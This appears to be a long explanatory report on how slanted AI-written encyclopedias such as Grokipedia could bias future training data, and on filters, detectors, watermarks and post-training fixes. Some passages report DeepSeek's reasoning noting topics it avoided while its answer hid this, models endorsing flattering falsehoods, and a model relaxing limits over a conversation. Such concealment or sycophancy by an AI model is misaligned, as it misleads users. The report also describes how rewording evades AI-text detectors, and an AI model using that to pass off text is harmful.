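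The GPT-2 experiment gives a very rough estimate of *g*. After the first round, its main chain contained no human text, so *a* was 1. The share of right-leaning articles rose from 20.4 points above balance in generation 0 to 34.3 points in generation 6. The lean therefore grew by about 9% per generation, which makes *g* about 1.09. With that value, the lean would keep growing only if model output supplied over 90% of the text. Returning a tenth of the human articles should have been just enough to make the lean shrink. It did shrink, but faster than the equation predicts.

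The equation is too simple. GPT-2's lean stopped growing after generation 6 even without human text, so *g* can't have been constant. Human text may also have its own lean, or acquire one if people repeat what chatbots tell them. The equation would then need another term, and the human share would no longer pull models toward zero.

### If the encyclopedia stops

A source that keeps publishing supplies new slanted text to every generation, so the models' lean settles at the resting point. If developers completely removed that source from their training data, *c* would become zero and only the feedback would remain. The lean would then shrink to *a* × *g* times its previous size in each generation.

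Suppose they removed the encyclopedia after generation 5 in the thinly covered case:

| Generation | Encyclopedia stays | Encyclopedia removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

On the widely covered subject, less than 6% of the already tiny lean would remain after two generations.

This is probably too optimistic, because the equation assumes that all the AI-written text in each generation's training data comes from the latest models, whereas older AI answers stay on the web. If the AI-written share were instead an equal mixture of output from every earlier generation, its lean would fall by only 23% between generations 5 and 10, compared with 92% in the simpler version. Keeping old text protects against model collapse, but it also makes the slant fade more slowly.

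If an encyclopedia stops publishing but stays online, crawlers can still collect its articles, as they could with Grokipedia's while its editing was halted in 2026. Such an encyclopedia loses influence only as other text accumulates. If the other text on a subject doubled, the encyclopedia's share would fall from 20% to 11%, and the resting point would fall from 0.50 to about 0.28 if *a* and *g* stayed the same. That doubling could take many years for a subject like Eldham, because few people write about it.

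### Several encyclopedias with different slants

With more than one slanted source, the first term of the equation becomes a sum:

*c*₁ × *s*₁ + *c*₂ × *s*₂ + …

Two encyclopedias with equal shares and equal but opposite slants cancel out. If a right-leaning one supplied 15% of the text about Eldham and an equally slanted left-leaning one supplied 5%, the net contribution would be 0.10 to the right. With the same feedback as before, the resting point would be 0.25. If developers replaced only the left-leaning encyclopedia with balanced human text, the resting point would rise to 0.375. Removing a slanted source can therefore make a model more slanted if the other side's source remains.

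Opposing leans would also have to balance within each subject. A left-leaning encyclopedia's long articles on labor law would not offset a right-leaning encyclopedia's articles on immigration. Koch and Posztos found that even Grokipedia moves different articles in different directions. An average near zero across all subjects could hide a lean on most of them.

A small imbalance may also matter more than the equation implies. Suppose 11 pages about Eldham oppose the minimum wage and 10 support it. A model that samples in proportion would write against it 52% of the time, so the next generation's training data would have nearly the same balance. But if the model always gave the more common view, it would write against the minimum wage every time, and a later model trained mostly on those answers would have few examples of the other side.

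The slants of opposing sources can also cancel out on average without making any single answer balanced. Language models learn which views go with which style of writing, so a model trained on both encyclopedias might reproduce the right-leaning account when a question contains conservative phrases and the left-leaning one when it contains progressive phrases. An audit that averaged the model's answers would find no lean, even though each user received a slanted account.

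## Finding and removing slanted synthetic text before training

How far a lean grows or fades depends partly on how much slanted text is in the training data. Developers can reduce that amount before training, but they can't rely on their ordinary filters to do it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Common Crawl archived 53 pages of the maze in 2025. Two of the crawls contained 36 of those pages, and one of the 36 passed the filtering for the FineWeb dataset. That page includes the words "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. A fluent, well-organized article with a political slant should get through far more easily.

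### Excluding a site by its address

An encyclopedia at one address is easy to exclude. A developer adds grokipedia.com to a list of blocked sites, and software drops every page whose address is on the list. This requires no language model and almost no computation, and it identifies the site each page came from without error. Many developers already have such a list. *AICC* (2025), which describes a web dataset of 7.3 trillion tokens, includes one in its standard cleaning procedure to keep out unsafe material. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes using another to remove news outlets, magazines and publishers for copyright reasons.

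A blocklist of copyrighted sources can change the slant of training data by accident. If it removes the only newspaper that covered Eldham's minimum wage, an AI-written encyclopedia left in the data will make up a larger share of the remaining text on the subject.

Excluding a site from the training data doesn't remove copies of its text on other sites, such as the copy of Grokipedia on Hugging Face or an article reprinted on a blog. Blocking known government and news sites would have missed most of the Chinese state-coordinated text in CulturaX. A blocklist would probably work much better against Grokipedia, because few sites have a reason to reprint it, whereas Chinese newspapers reprint government scripts on purpose. Nobody seems to have measured this.

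A developer who has the original articles can also search the rest of the training data for their wording. Like duplicate removal, this finds near-copies but misses paraphrases, such as a chatbot's answer that repeats the claim about the forty-one closed restaurants. The developer would also have to skip passages that Grokipedia took from Wikipedia to avoid deleting good copies of Wikipedia.

### Keeping only older text

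A developer can avoid nearly all AI text by using only crawls from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crawl date is the safe one to use because a saved page can't contain anything written after the crawl. *DatedGPT* (2026) used crawl dates to build twelve training sets, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with about 100 billion tokens each.

The date printed on a page is less reliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that owners often update a page without changing its original date. Collections of old text can also contain later information. The developers of Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, meant to train it only on text from before 1931. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* reports that it had still learned that Franklin D. Roosevelt became president in 1933.

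Excluding recent text makes a model less capable. *Introducing talkie* compares talkie with a twin trained on FineWeb. Talkie did worse on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the gap in knowledge. The developers suspect that scanning errors and the choice of subjects in old publications explain much of the rest. A 2022 cutoff would weaken a model far less, but would still leave it with no information about the past four years.

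Text from before ChatGPT can also be slanted, as Conservapedia and decades of state media show. AI text excluded earlier can also return at a later stage of training. DatedGPT avoids ready-made instruction data, some of it written by recent models, out of concern that it would contain knowledge from after the cutoff. It instead uses questions and answers made from each year's pages, with their wording restricted to keep outside information out. A recent model's political lean could also enter through instruction data.

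### AI-text detectors

Suppose a developer has one million pages, of which 24% are synthetic, roughly the share with AI text in the August 2026 crawl. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. If the developer deletes every flagged page, 216,000 synthetic pages and 7,600 human pages go. That leaves 24,000 synthetic pages among 776,400, or about 3%. In general, with a synthetic share *p*, a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

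synthetic share left = *p* × (1 − *s*) / [*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)].

Measured rates give quite different results. Most rates in the table are the error rates Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram, a free detector. The last row uses the best recent result for English.

| One million pages of each kind | Synthetic at first | Caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | Human pages lost | Synthetic afterwards |
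|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 24% | 90% | 1% | 7,600 | 3.1% |
| English only, Open Pangram | 32.8% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 30,200 | 12.3% |
| English and another language, Open Pangram | 20.2% | 72.5% | 28.5% | 227,400 | 8.9% |
| No English, Open Pangram | 17.0% | 36.3% | 1% | 8,300 | 11.6% |
| English only, Gemini 4 Carbon | 32.8% | 97% | 0.01% | 67 | 1.4% |

The free detector would delete more human-written pages than AI-written ones when pages mix English with another language, and it would miss almost two-thirds of the AI text on pages with no English. The 1% false-alarm rate in that row is the rate the researchers aimed for on benchmark text. The real rate is probably higher, because the same setting produced 4.5% on actual English pages. False alarms also cluster by site, apparently because some page templates trigger the detector, so a filter could delete an entire human-written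 site.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary chatbots could tell from a single document if a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, did about equally well. Real web pages may be harder. Gemini flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

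Price is the obstacle to checking a whole web crawl. Desai and colleagues report that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. At those prices, checking the 9.7 billion documents that remained in Olmo 3's data after deduplication would cost about $260 million or $3.6 billion, respectively. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram at about 30 texts a second. At that speed, the same job would take about ten years on one such setup, or about four days on a thousand. A developer could instead have a strong model label a sample and train a small classifier on the labels, as Hugging Face did to score educational value, but the small classifier would be less accurate.

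Detectors work best on text straight from a chatbot. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero each caught all 200 AI-written test documents, which included Wikipedia-style pages. Edited text is harder to detect. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that the Llama version of EditLens, the same open model that Visokay and colleagues used, caught 65% of human texts that an AI had heavily polished but only 8% of those with the lightest edits. Missing a light edit hardly matters for slant if the AI only fixed commas, but removing a single word can turn a "conspiracy theory" into a "theory". People can also hide AI text with rewording software. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors caught less than 4% of text reworded this way.

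Detectors can also fail when a new model is released. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 research abstracts. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases, but they caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary between successive versions.

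Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on three of OpenAI's latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A web crawl contains text from both old and new models, but covering every version at once is difficult. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors side by side, the detectors together wrongly flagged 12% of the human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions wrongly flagged under 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

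A developer looking only for copies of Grokipedia has an advantage, because the site offers millions of examples of Grok's writing on which to train a detector. In the study, which did not include any version of Grok, detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on typically found 99.9% of its rewrites. A detector trained on Grokipedia might well recognize Grok's articles on other sites, but it could fail after the next change of model and probably wouldn't recognize another chatbot's paraphrase.

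Developers can sample flagged pages less often instead of deleting them. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector's confidence to decide how often to sample each text, so that probable human text appeared more often in the training data. They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, retraining them on mixtures of Wikipedia text and model output. The method prevented collapse, and the models improved when there was enough human text. They measured the quality and variety of the output but not its politics.

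### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company adds to a model's text as the model produces it. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the software slightly favors words from one half. A 200-word text written by a human should contain about 100 favored words. Chance alone would produce 130 or more in fewer than one in 50,000 such texts, so anyone with the key who finds that many can be fairly sure the text came from the model.

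Watermark detection works only if the company that makes the model adds the watermark and lets other developers check for it. It misses text from models without a watermark, including open models whose users have switched it off. Rewording gradually removes the watermark, and very short texts have too few words to test.

A signed provenance record is a statement of who or what made a file and when, with a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if someone alters the file. It can be more informative than a watermark because it can include the model's name and the date. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Massin, a Google policy executive, says the company is adopting the industry's C2PA standard for such records alongside its own watermark, SynthID.

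Signed records of a text's origin work poorly for web text because they are easily lost. Copying and pasting an article removes the record, as does the first step of most training pipelines, which keeps only a page's running text. A developer would have to read the records before that step, and couldn't tell from a missing record who wrote the page.

SpaceXSI does not appear to have said whether Grokipedia's articles have a watermark or a signed record. The address already identifies pages on the site itself, so a durable watermark would be most useful for copies elsewhere.

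### Testing a whole collection

SynthSentry, which Myakala and colleagues released in September 2026, scores a whole collection of documents at once. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the rarer phrases run out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. To know what is normal, it needs a sample of similar text from before AI writing was common. The score is the distance from that sample:

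score = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)].

Here *f* holds the collection's three measurements, *μ* holds their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. If the measurements were unrelated, a collection two standard deviations from average on two of them and one on the third would score √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

The tests so far are tiny. Myakala and colleagues built 36 small collections of text from a handful of ordinary sentences and six repetitive templates. Ranking them by the score matched their degree of contamination with a correlation of 0.93, but ranking them by variety of vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. On clean text from six fields, the method flagged 4% to 7% of documents when set to flag 5%. An earlier way of setting the threshold had flagged 21% in three of those fields.

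They also removed the most suspicious parts of a collection that was 70% synthetic and trained a small model on the rest. This didn't improve the model's recall of eight invented facts, because recall was already nearly perfect. Removing 75% of the collection made recall worse, because they had started to delete the facts too.

A test run on a whole web crawl would probably not detect Grokipedia, because its share of the text is too small to change the averages much. It makes more sense to test one website at a time, which might reveal an AI-written encyclopedia that isn't labeled as AI-written.

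### Why finding AI text doesn't find slant

Watermarks, detectors and SynthSentry give evidence of where text came from, and most AI text has no particular slant. Suppose 2% of the million pages in the detector example are slanted, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The filter would remove 4,472 of the 20,000 slanted pages, or 22%. It would also remove about 219,000 pages that weren't slanted, such as product descriptions, recipes and articles whose authors had a chatbot correct their English. The remaining slanted pages, nearly all written by people, would stay in the data.

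Removing all AI-written text from a training set could shift its political slant to the right, because most leading chatbots lean left of center in tests and their text may too. Removing only Grokipedia would probably shift it slightly to the left. No published study seems to have measured either effect.

Many developers couldn't apply a strict ban on AI text, because they produce trillions of tokens of it themselves by having models rewrite web pages. They could still run a detector on the original pages before rewriting them. Afterwards, everything would look synthetic, and a detector couldn't tell an article written by a person from one written by Grok.

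### Whether developers should filter by viewpoint

A developer could instead train a classifier to find slanted pages, whoever wrote them. This requires a decision about what counts as neutral, and any error in that decision biases the filtered data. Suppose the pages on minimum wages are spread evenly from −1 (strongly in favor) to +1 (strongly against), and the developer keeps those within 0.5 of neutral. If the developer puts neutral at 0, the remaining pages average 0. If they put it at 0.2, the remaining pages run from −0.3 to 0.7 and average 0.2, so the filter has made a balanced collection slanted.

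A filter that treats Wikipedia as neutral would inherit any slant Wikipedia has. A classifier can also mislabel description as advocacy, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge about theirs. A filter that uses such a classifier might delete accurate biographies of strongly partisan politicians and keep vague ones.

Supporters of viewpoint filtering can reply that leaving the data alone is not neutral. Developers already decide which pages to keep and how often to repeat them, and those decisions favor encyclopedia-style text. One company with enough computing power can publish six million articles, regardless of how many people share the views in them. On a subject like Eldham, that company's article could supply most of what a model learns about it. A developer who does nothing about this lets whichever publisher produces the most text determine the slant of the training data.

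That is a good reason to act, but it leaves open who would decide what counts as neutral. Viewpoint filters would let a few companies decide which political arguments their models learn, and users couldn't see what was missing. A model that has never read the restaurant owners' case would also be worse at explaining or answering it. Deleting a true page about restaurant closures would leave only the page about falling poverty, so it would be better to add missing facts than to delete true ones.

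Rules that ignore political direction avoid much of this difficulty. A developer could exclude every encyclopedia whose articles no person reviews, or limit how much of the text on any subject can come from one site. The same rule would apply to left-leaning and right-leaning publishers, and the developer could state it publicly in one sentence. The results could still favor one side. For example, if the largest AI-written encyclopedia leans right, excluding all AI-written encyclopedias moves the data left, and a careful developer would measure that shift. But such rules seem a better starting point than using a classifier to judge which opinions are acceptable.

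### What developers disclose and what the law requires

No major developer appears to have published a list of AI-written encyclopedias that it excludes from training. The blocklists developers describe mostly concern safety or copyright, and even the *EngGPT2* report includes only part of its list. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has blocked Grokipedia, kept it or never considered it.

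Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video generated by their AI systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came on the market on or after that date. Older systems had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

Since August 2, publishers have had a separate duty to clearly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The trade site Net Influencer notes an exception for text that an editor has approved. Only Grok can approve changes on Grokipedia, so SpaceXSI would have trouble relying on that exception where the Act applies.

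The Commission's code is voluntary. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Companies that sign the code also promise to make the marks as hard to remove as they can, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Nearly 200 organizations had signed by the end of July. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations and sign EU's AI labeling* (2026) names Meta, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

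The marking rules apply to the companies that generate and publish AI text. They don't require a developer to look for the marks when collecting web pages or to leave marked pages out of a training set.

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the rules for such models have applied since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template for the summary, companies list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, and small companies provide a shorter list. Grokipedia is large enough that it should appear on a company's list if the company's own crawler collected most of it. The template does not require companies to list the sites they left out.

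California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a general summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners of the data and whether the developer used synthetic data. A developer could probably comply by naming Common Crawl, without listing any of the websites in it. The state's law on marking AI-generated content, SB 942, was delayed by an amendment and was due to take effect on August 2, 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to AI-written encyclopedia articles.

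## Correcting a lean after training

Some slanted pages will get past any filter, and a developer may notice a model's lean only after training it. The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch without those pages, but this is very expensive. Much cheaper methods can change how a model answers political questions, though it is far less clear that they change what it writes in an encyclopedia article.

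### Remedies short of retraining

A developer can train the model further on text that leans the other way. The Grokipedia experiment in effect did this, and about 165 million tokens of Grokipedia erased Qwen3-8B's preference for left-wing arguments. That is roughly 1/36,000 as much text as Olmo 3 was pretrained on. Mind Matters (2024) quotes an earlier finding by David Rozado that moving a model to a chosen political position takes only modest computing power and a small amount of custom training text.

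But a general correction can miss a lean on a particular subject. Suppose a model leans left by 0.10 on each of 99 widely covered subjects but leans right by 0.72 on Eldham's minimum wage, because it learned about the town from a slanted encyclopedia. Its average lean over the 100 subjects is about 0.09 to the left. If the developer moves every answer 0.09 to the right, the average becomes about zero, but the lean on Eldham grows to 0.81.

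Post-training can reward balanced answers directly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards responses closer to a written list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The company also uses a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic says the prompt makes a substantial difference but is not foolproof.

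Removing what a model has learned, known as unlearning, is harder. In a common version, the developer adjusts the weights to minimize

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to remove,

so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text and stays good at the rest. If λ is too small, the unwanted material survives, and if it is too large, related knowledge suffers. To check the result, researchers can train the model briefly on a little related text. If the removed material quickly comes back, the method had only hidden it.

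Unlearning suits a specific target, such as the text of one book. A slant is harder to specify, because it may come from thousands of articles that are individually accurate. Making a model forget the forty-one restaurants in Eldham would delete a true fact. Finding and reversing the internal change that produces the lean may be more practical. In one of the subliminal-learning experiments, reversing such a change removed over half of a model's new preference for an animal, but a political outlook is much more complicated.

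A chatbot can also look up better sources while it answers. A model that had learned only about the town's restaurants could still report both the restaurants and the poverty if it looked up the poverty figures. This works immediately, but it doesn't help when the model writes from memory. The result also depends on the sources and how the model uses them. Grokipedia's articles still leaned even though Grok drew on web sources to write them.

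### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic's test, called Paired Prompts, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. It has 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and 9 kinds of task. A language model then grades the responses on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether the two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
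- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

The first published comparison, from November 2025, covered six models. Anthropic gave separate figures on the second and third measures for only some of them.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
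| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, which raises a concern about bias because Anthropic's own models were among those graded. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

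Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt, scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Much of the improvement came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user.

The score doesn't show which side the failures favored. A model whose few failures all hurt conservatives would get the same score as one whose failures were evenly divided. An even-handed model can also produce one-sided text. A model that writes equally good essays for either side passes, but if 70% of its users ask for the case against minimum wages, 70% of the essays they publish will make that case.

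OpenAI measures something different. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, made by wording each of 100 topics in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
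- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of those could show bias under the same estimate.

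These figures are more than a year old. They also exclude answers that rely on web search, so they don't measure what happens when ChatGPT retrieves a Grokipedia article.

### Independent tests in 2026

Independent testers found larger differences between models, and their results partly conflict. In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

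OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit is artificial, but Gemini included both sides within it. The Post asked each question five times, and the balance of answers stayed fairly stable.

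Claude's results in the two kinds of test are compatible. A model could write equally good essays for and against Eldham's wage increase, yet support the increase when a user asks for a verdict in 30 words. Anthropic's test includes opinion questions, but they are only one of its nine kinds of task.

A Swedish study is more relevant to training data because it tested longer writing. Six models each wrote about three texts for every combination of 107 political issues and 77 tasks, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, for a total of just over 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models were near the middle of Swedish politics and that GPT was mostly neutral. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, and the researchers saw more of Musk's values in its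 texts.

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test but stood out for its neutrality in the Swedish one. Both results could be right, because the tests differed in country, length and task, and perhaps in model version. A developer can't assume that a good score on one kind of writing carries over to another.

### Whether the lean is gone or covered

If post-training only hides a lean, the lean should reappear when conditions change, and the simplest change is to remove the system prompt. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without one, so its balance on the tested requests doesn't depend on hidden instructions. That balance could still come from different pretraining data as well as better post-training.

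The results are less encouraging for two models whose owners wanted them to lean right. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. Both cases are consistent with Rozado's finding that a model's politics are easy to change, because he trained on text chosen for that purpose and Gab may have done much less. The Post also supplied its own system prompt, which may have replaced Gab's usual instructions.

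The best evidence that a lean can survive post-training comes from prompting models in different languages. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models, including some that were new in 2026, described China more favorably in Chinese than in English. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four older models, found that DeepSeek's ratings of Xi Jinping and China were also higher in Chinese. Anthropic tests harmful requests in seven languages, but its political test mainly concerns American politics. OpenAI started its political testing with US English and says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere.

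The audit also found that DeepSeek left out material it evidently still had. When researchers asked it to rate Xi, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, but its final answer did not mention this. Such restrictions may also block attacks better than flattery. The more favorably DeepSeek and GPT rated a leader, the more they agreed with flattering falsehoods about that leader. GPT usually rejected hostile falsehoods, and DeepSeek blocked some. Grokipedia tends to describe politicians warmly, so safeguards designed to catch attacks might miss much of its slant.

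Political balance in long conversations is largely untested. Anthropic's political test uses one request at a time, and the Swedish researchers left conversations for later work. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. Those tests concerned harmful requests, so they are only a reason to check whether political balance also weakens over a conversation.

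### When the model writes reference articles

Neither company's published test asks for an encyclopedia article. The question of whether minimum wages work is recognizably political, and post-training has taught the model to give both sides. A request for an article about Eldham doesn't look political, but the model still has to choose a handful of facts about the town, and it could include the restaurants and omit the fall in poverty without expressing an opinion.

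Grok is the closest thing to a real test. In November 2025, within three weeks of Grokipedia's launch, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness. Yet Grokipedia's coverage of politicians was to the right of Wikipedia's, and the Post later found that Grok's short answers leaned left more often than right. The comparison is loose because xAI hasn't disclosed Grok's instructions and Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, but it suggests that a high score in conversation doesn't guarantee even-handed articles.

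A better test would give a model ten equally well-sourced facts about a subject, five that help each side, and ask for an article that uses only six of them. One article would show little, but over 1,000 articles, a difference of five percentage points in how often the two kinds of fact appeared would be about five times the sampling error, if the choices were independent. Researchers could also change only a politician's party and compare the resulting biographies.

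A model that passed could still produce a slanted encyclopedia. In the LLMpedia experiment, giving the model a political persona changed the articles. The Swedish researchers found that models largely complied when told to argue for or against a proposal. Anthropic lets business customers configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. Post-training therefore mostly affects accidental slant rather than slant that a publisher asks for.

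### Tracing an answer to its sources

A developer who found a lean in a model's articles would want to know which training documents caused it. The simplest tool searches the training data for word sequences that also appear in those articles. It finds copied wording but misses documents that changed the model's emphasis without being copied.

Influence functions aim to estimate cause and effect. They ask how much more likely the model would be to give an answer if one training document had counted slightly more:

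influence ≈ *a*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *d*.

Here *a* is the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely, and *d* is the change that would make the document more likely. *H* measures how much changing each weight would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. For example, a toy model with two weights might have *a* = (2, 1) and *d* = (3, −1), with *H* equal to 2 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The influence is 2 × 3 / 2 + 1 × (−1) / 1 = 2, which is positive, so the document made the answer more likely.

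A real model has billions of weights, and *H* has an entry for every pair of them, so researchers have to approximate it. Calculating *d* for every document takes about as much computation as another pass through the training data. The formula also estimates the effect of a small change near the finished model, which may differ from the effect of removing a million articles and retraining.

Slant is also hard to trace to its source in the training data. Many articles may each contribute a tiny amount, so a list of the ten most influential documents could look harmless. If the developer had rewritten the web pages, the trace would end at a paraphrase with nothing to show that it came from Grokipedia. Tracing also can't identify a missing document, such as a page about poverty that no crawler collected. And because tracing requires the weights and the training data, outsiders can use it only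 on open models such as Olmo 3.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

The US government has set a target for correcting political lean in the AI it buys. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and says developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule leaves a gap because it covers only intentional bias, and a lean picked up from a slanted encyclopedia in a web crawl is normally accidental.

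The order covers only government purchases, but it could also affect consumer chatbots, because a company may not want to maintain two versions of its model. Fortune (2025) describes the procurement rules and complaints about bias as business pressures on the whole industry. Anthropic had been publishing political bias assessments since February 2025, before the order, so the rules can't be the only reason for such tests.

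Supporters of the order can fairly argue that a government shouldn't pay for a model that favors one side, and that models leaned left in many tests. Democrats feared that the order would push AI to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that making models more conservative to please officials would undermine trust. Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed significantly as Washington's politics shifted.

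Presenting both sides is the most popular remedy. In an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, 10,000 Americans preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party. But someone still has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides. When the Post asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, Gemini gave both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Many scholars object that a middle position is itself political and tends to benefit whichever side is stronger.

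An alternative is to offer several models with openly different values and let people choose. No single company or government would then define the political center, and users would know the values of the model they chose. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, wants companies to make their models' values clear. This approach depends on accurate descriptions, however, and Arya's mostly left-leaning answers show that a company's description of its model can be wrong.

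A choice of chatbots also wouldn't balance the training data if only one of their owners published encyclopedia articles by the million.
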